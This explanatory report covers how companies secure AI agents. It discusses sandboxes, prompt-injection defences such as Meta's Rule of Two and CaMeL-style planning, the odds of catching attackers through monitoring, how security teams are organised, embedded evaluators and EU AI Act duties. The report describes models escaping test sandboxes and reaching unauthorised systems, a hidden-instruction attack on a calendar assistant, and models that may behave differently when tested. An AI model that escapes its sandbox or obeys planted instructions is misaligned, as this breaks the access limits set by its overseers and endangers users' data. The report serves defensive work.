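A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and connections. If an agent deletes everything inside it, the user's files outside it are safe. Its weak points are the places where it has to connect to something else.

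One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox. The model could send code to a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that ran outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that made the compiler fetch files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same earlier without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident as minor because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

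Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three worse failures, in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A company that relies on a sandbox has to test the sandbox's isolation as carefully as it tests the model.

According to Willison, vendors have usually repaired prompt injection flaws in their products by limiting outward connections to stop stolen data from leaving. The common method is a list of permitted addresses, which fails if a permitted service will forward requests to any other address, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

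Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a stricter limit for a travel assistant, which may open only addresses returned by a trusted source, such as a search service, and not ones it has composed itself. Thieves usually hide stolen data inside a newly composed address, so the limit blocks that method even if the model cooperates fully with them. It also blocks some useful work, such as filling in a hotel's search form when that requires composing a new address.

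### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's rule is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing the data through planted text, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. He aims the rule particularly at people who connect tools from different vendors through MCP, because no single vendor can check the combination for them.

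Meta adapted this into its "Rule of Two". Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

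A calendar assistant might read the user's calendar, process invitations from anyone and reply to them. A stranger could then send an invitation with hidden instructions to include the week's other meetings in the reply. The company can prevent this by removing any one of these three abilities.

| Element removed | What changes | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant sees only entries and invitations written by colleagues | Help with invitations from customers, job applicants and anyone new | An attacker takes over a colleague's account |
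| Private data | The assistant sees only which hours are free | Advice on which meeting to move, and briefings based on earlier notes | A stranger learns when the user is busy, or fills the calendar with junk |
| A way out | The assistant drafts replies for the user to send, and loads no outside links or images | Automatic replies, including at night | A hidden instruction distorts a summary, or deletes a meeting |

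The measure in each row is harder to carry out than it looks. Old calendar entries may contain text that outsiders wrote, so blocking new invitations is not enough. The assistant can also leak private information through the calendar itself, because if it adds a private note to a meeting that a stranger is attending, the stranger can read it.

The two rules differ on the deleted meeting in the last row. Willison's rule concerns data theft, so an assistant that can't send anything out satisfies it. Under Meta's rule, which also covers changes, the assistant would still need the user's approval before moving or deleting a meeting.

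A company can often narrow an element instead of removing it. For example, the assistant might be allowed to answer a stranger automatically, but only by choosing one of 16 half-hour slots, which ordinary code inserts into a fixed sentence. A hijacked model could still leak data through its choice of slot, but each choice carries only four bits of information, and a random ten-character password of letters and digits contains about 60. The attacker would need at least 15 invitations to obtain the password, and a limit of two automatic replies per stranger would prevent that. The user keeps most of the automatic scheduling but loses friendly, personal replies.

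Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it could research on the open web first, then lose its outside connections before it opens private files. The connections have to stay off because any hostile text it read is still in the model's context. A new session removes that text only if it starts empty, so an assistant that loads saved notes about the user may carry a planted instruction into the new session.

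Meta acknowledges that some popular uses do not fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive. The rule also does not prevent hallucinations or mistakes that no attacker caused, so a calendar assistant with no private data and no way to send data out can still get a date wrong.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs recover part of the functionality lost under the rule by letting the system read a stranger's text without letting that text determine its next action. Dziemian and colleagues call for more defences of this kind. Willison has called one of them, CaMeL, a promising direction.

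Suppose the user asks the calendar assistant to move a meeting to the time that Priya suggests in her latest email. A design of this type could work as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a fixed list of steps: find Priya's latest email, get the suggested time from it, move the meeting.
2. Ordinary code fetches the email and gives it to a reading model, which has no tools.
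3. The reading model may return only a date and time. Code rejects anything else.
4. Code moves the meeting to that time.

If the email contains an order to forward the user's messages, the planning model never sees it and the reading model can't carry it out. The attacker can still get the meeting moved to the wrong time, since the time has to come from the email. If the reading model could return free text, and a later step sent that text to someone, the attacker could do more harm. So the code also has to track which values came from outsiders and restrict where they can go.

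None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way, so their results aren't evidence against such designs. The protection depends on the code and the rules people write for it, and either can contain mistakes.

This design suits routine tasks with predictable steps much better than open-ended research, because the planning model has to choose the steps before the email is read. It can't handle a request like "do whatever Priya asks". An agent looking for the cause of a software fault has a similar problem, since each file it reads determines where it should look next. Using two models can also add delay and expense.

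### Logging and detection

Logs help a company investigate afterwards, but people can rarely use them to supervise an agent as it works because, according to Dziemian and colleagues, the logs and the model's written reasoning are too long and complicated. Someone also has to look at the right records soon enough, which OpenAI failed to do after the Medicare breach.

Automatic detection works best alongside a model that is hard to trick, because the attacker then has to fail many times first. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the company notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and blocks the attacker. If attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is

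$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

If monitoring detects 1% of failed attempts, an attacker whose attempts work 10% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding before being detected. If only 0.1% of attempts work, that chance falls to about 9%, and detecting 10% of failures reduces it to about 1%. But more sensitive monitoring also flags honest users more often, and someone has to investigate those false alarms.

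The calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the victim. If the attacker practises with private accounts instead, as Zenity Labs did with Comet, the failed attempts never reach the victim's company, and only the vendor has a chance of noticing them.

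## How do companies organise their AI security teams?

The protections around an AI product usually belong to different people. The model's developers can retrain it, the product's programmers decide which tools it gets, and a central security department often keeps the logs. A company has to decide who does which part of this work and who settles disagreements. Large companies usually combine several of these arrangements:

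| Arrangement | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI security team | Applies the same rules everywhere and notices when two products share a flaw | Knows each product less well, and may keep developers waiting |
| Specialists in product teams | Catch a risky design while it is still cheap to change | Work alongside people who want to launch, and may not hear what other teams have learned |
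| Separate red team | Has no stake in the product passing | Can test only some products, and leaves the repairs to others |
| Joint security and safety desk | Handles reports that involve both | Needs staff who can judge a server flaw and a harmful answer |
| Outside contractors | Bring rare skills and few assumptions about the product | See only what the client shows them, and take much of their knowledge away with them |

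### Microsoft's central rules and its testers

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Vice presidents from across the business sit on it, and leaders in each division put its policies into practice. Below them, "champions" in the product groups help colleagues follow the rules day to day. Microsoft's responsible AI team covers more than security. The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) reports that the team grew to 400 people in 2023, more than half of whom worked on responsible AI full-time.

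In 2024, Microsoft appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for a part of the business such as gaming or AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* says Microsoft's red teams answer directly to its global security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy. This reporting line makes it harder for a product manager to soften their findings. The article doesn't mention the AI red team by name, so that team may report to someone else.

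Microsoft's AI red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. At the 2025 rate, the red team could have attacked only about 4% of them, even if each operation had covered a different one. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess the rest themselves. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then selects the requirements that apply. A wrong answer could give a risky product too light a review, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

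Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and arranges meetings, is an example of how the groups work together. A central team for sensitive uses and the AI red team identified the main risks, including indirect prompt injection. The product team then ran its own tests and added protections, such as making the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no success rates. The product team was testing its own work, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

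Microsoft used ten outside firms for general AI testing over the past year, and another eight firms and government institutes for specialised dangers such as biological weapons. A December 2025 case study by the security company NetSPI describes its part in this work. NetSPI first worked with Microsoft on a standard method that set the scope and grading. It then ran 28 tests, which informed work on more than 70 products, and found 126 vulnerabilities. NetSPI wrote the study to attract customers and doesn't say how many vulnerabilities were at each severity level, so the total is hard to interpret. NetSPI's findings go through the same repair and retesting process as Microsoft's other security findings.

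Once a product is on sale, the Microsoft Security Response Center receives reports from outsiders about both security and safety. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI cases. In Microsoft's breakdown of the year's cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7.4% were not safety harms, and staff could not reproduce 4.5%. About 40% of cases therefore ended without a confirmed problem, even though they had passed the first round of sorting. The centre shares 13 written incident playbooks with the product and legal groups, and they rehearse them together.

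### One desk or two for security and safety

Google distinguishes vulnerabilities from abuse risks, which its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define as product features that can cause unexpected damage when used in unexpected ways. Vulnerabilities need to be fixed, but a feature that can be abused often has to stay, with protections against large-scale misuse. Hidden text that makes an assistant forward someone's email arguably fits both categories, since forwarding email is a normal feature. Because Google has a single reward panel, researchers don't have to argue about which category applies.

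Reports of harmful answers, which arrive through each product's feedback function, go to Google's AI safety teams rather than its bounty panel. As Kotsovinos and Flynn explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025), those teams can give the whole model further training, which the panel can't arrange. Google also has an AI red team, introduced in 2023, that works alongside its older red team for ordinary systems.

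OpenAI has separate bounty teams for safety and security. It assigns reports partly by "ownership", which presumably means which team is responsible for the affected part of the product. This split lets each team specialise, but the security bounty pays much more than the safety bounty, so a researcher's reward may depend on an internal division of work that outsiders can't see. Google avoids this problem by using a single panel.

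Anthropic's application security team runs the company's bug bounty, according to *Team Pillars*, an Anthropic guide for job candidates hosted on an outside website. A reposted Anthropic job advertisement, *Application Security Engineer*, describes the same duty. The team also reviews designs before launch, so people who see a flaw in one product can look for it in the next. The guide describes other teams that manage the identities of long-running agents, investigate incidents, and build shared components meant to rule out whole classes of flaws.

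Anthropic has a separate department called Safeguards with its own testers. The job advert *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) covers attacks on product infrastructure, payment fraud and misuse of new AI abilities, and Anthropic asks applicants for experience with prompt injection in agents. *Lead, Frontier Red Team* advertises for the head of another group, which researches how AI can find and repair software flaws.

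A prompt injection that steals email could concern both application security and Safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "adversarial testing of our models" from the security channel but covers ordinary flaws such as SQL injection. An attack that hijacks an agent through its model and then exploits a faulty permission check involves both categories. A joint desk would help most with reports like this, because the two halves may look minor when different teams grade them.

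### Contractors and government testers

OpenAI hires the security company SpecterOps to carry out realistic attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes this work as continuous and says it also tests whether the company's defenders notice an attack. A bug bounty is poorly suited to this because its rules usually restrict which systems outsiders may test. Anthropic's public programme also excludes social engineering, which is how many real break-ins start.

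Anthropic gave government testers from the United States and Britain more access than an ordinary researcher gets, including direct access to its classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testers could use the scores to see how close each attack came to working. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker the same advantage. Anthropic was in touch with the testers daily during critical phases and found that long collaborations uncovered more complex flaws than single tests.

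### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

Outside testers used to focus on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

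In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
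| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. It may also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, but Transluce can reveal which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

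Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If Transluce found something similar, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from the assessment.

Apollo Research's terms also limit what it can repeat from conversations with employees. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

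Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

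The criticism seems right about the promise, but METR's choice of what to investigate and Transluce's right to report refusals are improvements on a contractor's private report. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Bounty programmes commonly ask for the same delay, which is reasonable if it has a limit.

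These assessments mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. They are unlikely to find a missing permission check in ChatGPT, so OpenAI still needs its bounty hunters and SpecterOps for that.

### When a company uses someone else's AI

Microsoft also buys AI applications, and in 2026 it added rules for doing so to its internal standard. Before a team introduces another company's application, it must read the developer's documentation, check whether Microsoft restricts the intended use, and assess how people might misuse the product. The team also decides who can stop the application, writes an incident plan and, where appropriate, tells the developer about problems it finds.

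Microsoft follows similar practices when its own engineers use GitHub Copilot. A few teams tried it first, Microsoft limits which models may work on sensitive code, and people review proposed changes. Most of these steps don't require an AI researcher, so a bank or retailer could give them to its existing security staff, provided that each AI product has a named person responsible for its permissions.

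Hiring specialists is expensive. The Safeguards job at Anthropic pays $320,000 to $405,000, more than twice the top of the range in the isecjobs listing for a senior AI security engineer. Smaller companies may do better to hire a contractor for a pre-launch test and spend the rest of the money on staff who maintain permissions and read logs.

### Who owns a flaw that involves three companies?

Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software company, which built it on a third company's model. The insurer gives the assistant an account that can open every customer's file. A claimant uploads a repair bill containing hidden text, and the assistant emails the claimant a stranger's medical report.

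| Company | What it controls | What it can change | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The assistant's account | Limit the assistant to the claim it is working on, or disconnect it | Within hours |
| Software company | The tools and the code around the model | Make the email tool reject documents from other claims | In days or weeks |
| Model maker | The model's training | Make the model less likely to follow hidden text | In months, and only partly |

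The insurer should act first, because it can stop the leak soonest and must also deal with the person whose report leaked. The software company should take responsibility for the flaw, because it can make this theft impossible for all its customers, even if the model still follows the hidden text. It should also send the example to the model maker to use in training.

The software company might object that the insurer granted too much access. That is a fair defence if the company offered a narrower setting and explained the danger. If the assistant works only with an account that can open everything, the insurer merely accepted a decision the software company had made.

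Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that model developers, app builders and users must each contribute. This is true, but each can also use it as a reason to wait for the others. A contract can prevent that by specifying who receives reports, who may disconnect the assistant, and how quickly each company must tell the others. Since January 2026, Microsoft has published 20 documents that explain what its AI applications and platforms do and what customers should do themselves. These help only if someone at the customer's company reads them before choosing the permissions.

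A customer may also depend on its vendor to find out what happened. In its 2026 report, Microsoft returns to what appears to be the gap in Copilot's audit log that Zack Korman found. Microsoft's separate internal logs had captured the missing activity, and it searched more than 90 million entries to identify customers who might have been affected. It found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation.

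That is reassuring about outside attackers, but less so about a customer's own staff. If an employee copied client lists before joining a competitor, Microsoft's investigators might see only someone opening files they had permission to read, while the employer would know why that was suspicious. Microsoft was responsible for the flaw and fixed it, but only the customer could judge some of the consequences. Korman's complaint about the lack of a notice is also stronger because Microsoft's internal logs held information that could have filled the gaps.

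### What the EU AI Act requires of these teams

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the Cyber Resilience Act, divides duties in a similar way between companies that make general-purpose models, those that supply AI systems, and those that use them. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments delay the rules for many high-risk systems and give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

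| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Makers of general-purpose models | In force |
| Test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | In force |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Suppliers of generative AI systems | In force, since 2 December for systems already on the market before August |
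| Make the system resistant to attack, keep logs and allow human oversight | Suppliers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the two December dates. The duties on general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions noted in May 2026 that, under the political agreement, the AI Office would still start enforcement on 2 August 2026.

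The second row affects security teams at the largest AI companies most directly. The law now requires these companies to do adversarial testing, and someone has to keep records of it that a regulator can inspect. The companies must also report incidents, so the people handling an incident need a quick way to reach the legal department. Microsoft's shared playbooks provide one. Microsoft has also added a deputy security chief for EU cybersecurity law.

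Companies can use the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is meant for the makers of the most powerful models. Under the transparency chapter, Microsoft published a description of its image model MAI-Image-1 and a summary of the model's training data.

These duties on general-purpose models generally don't apply to a company that only uses another company's model. The rules for high-risk systems will reach many more companies. David C's example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs would probably count as high-risk. From December 2027, the supplier of such a tool will have to protect it against applicants who try to manipulate it, and the employer will have to assign competent people to oversee it. Until then, whether the employer has anyone overseeing the tool depends mostly on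 its own policies and its contract with the supplier.
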